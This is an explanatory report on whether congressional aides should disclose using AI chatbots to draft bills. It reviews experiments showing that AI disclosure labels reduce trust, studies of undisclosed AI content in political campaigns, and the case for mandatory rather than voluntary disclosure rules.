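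The experiment closest to politics, reported in *SB4 AI Disclosure on Technology* (2025) by Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University and three colleagues, tested AI labels on campaign advertisements. The labels generally hurt candidates, whether the use of AI was deceptive or harmless. Labels on attack ads hurt the candidate who ran the ad more than they hurt the target. One label, based on a Michigan law, stated that the ad had been manipulated and showed speech or conduct that never happened. That is practically an accusation of lying, so a neutral statement about who drafted a section of a bill should do less harm.

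### What the experiments mean for the House

If disclosure lowers trust, whether an aide benefits from it depends on how likely undisclosed use is to be exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor's trust in an aide falls 18 points if the aide discloses using Claude and 27 points if the use is exposed. With a 10% chance of exposure, silence lowers trust by an average of 2.7 points. Disclosure preserves more trust on average only if the chance of exposure is above two-thirds, because 18 is two-thirds of 27. In the House the chance seems far lower than that, judging by how rarely a slip like the one in Luna's summary comes to light.

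*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) found that detectable AI content in campaign material increased significantly from 2023 to 2025 and that campaigns often left it undisclosed. Nearly half of US states ban or require labels on "materially deceptive" AI content in elections, but these laws leave out many ordinary uses. Persuading voters isn't equivalent to drafting a bill, but the finding is a reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure in the House.

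If Schilke and Reimann's result holds in the House, a mandatory rule wouldn't remove the penalty for disclosing AI use. Under a voluntary system, an aide who discloses it looks worse than a colleague who used Claude and kept quiet. But a mandatory rule would force that colleague to either accept the same penalty or lie.

A loss of trust can also be useful. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* discusses whether trust in AI is "calibrated", meaning it matches what AI can reliably do. An attorney who learns that a chatbot wrote a draft and nobody checked the citations should trust those citations less. The trust penalty does harm when it falls equally on an aide who checked every citation. Rewording a disclosure didn't remove the penalty in the experiments, so careful aides may struggle to get credit for their work, and some may decide it is easier not to disclose.

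The penalty for disclosing AI use is probably smaller in the drafting office than in experiments. Confidentiality protects the aide there, and an attorney can check the text instead of relying on an impression of the sender, whereas participants in an experiment usually have only a description to judge by. The aide's supervisor is more like the participants in Schilke and Reimann's studies, because a supervisor decides on promotions and may well care who did the work.

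Voters are harder to predict. Almost none will read a disclosure line in the Congressional Record, but an opponent could put it in an advertisement. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea faced a backlash in October 2026 after he cited Google's Gemini to support letting the heads of investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings. Coglianese told NPR that Koreans objected that they had elected "a president, not an algorithm", and he thought Americans might feel the same. He also described an "ick factor" about laws from a nonhuman source, but said AI could reduce human mistakes and prejudice.

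*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* suggests that AI use may make politicians seem less authentic, and it cites research in which citizens valued authenticity above competence and even integrity. Bills may provoke less of this reaction than speeches, because people expect a speech to express what a member thinks, but few imagine that members write the legal text of bills themselves. Any penalty for using AI may also fade as AI becomes more common, though Schilke and Reimann consider this an open question.

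The trust experiments don't measure whether disclosure leads to better bills. Researchers could run a more relevant experiment by giving experienced drafters the same flawed bill, telling half of them that a chatbot wrote the first version, and comparing how many errors each group finds and how long each takes.
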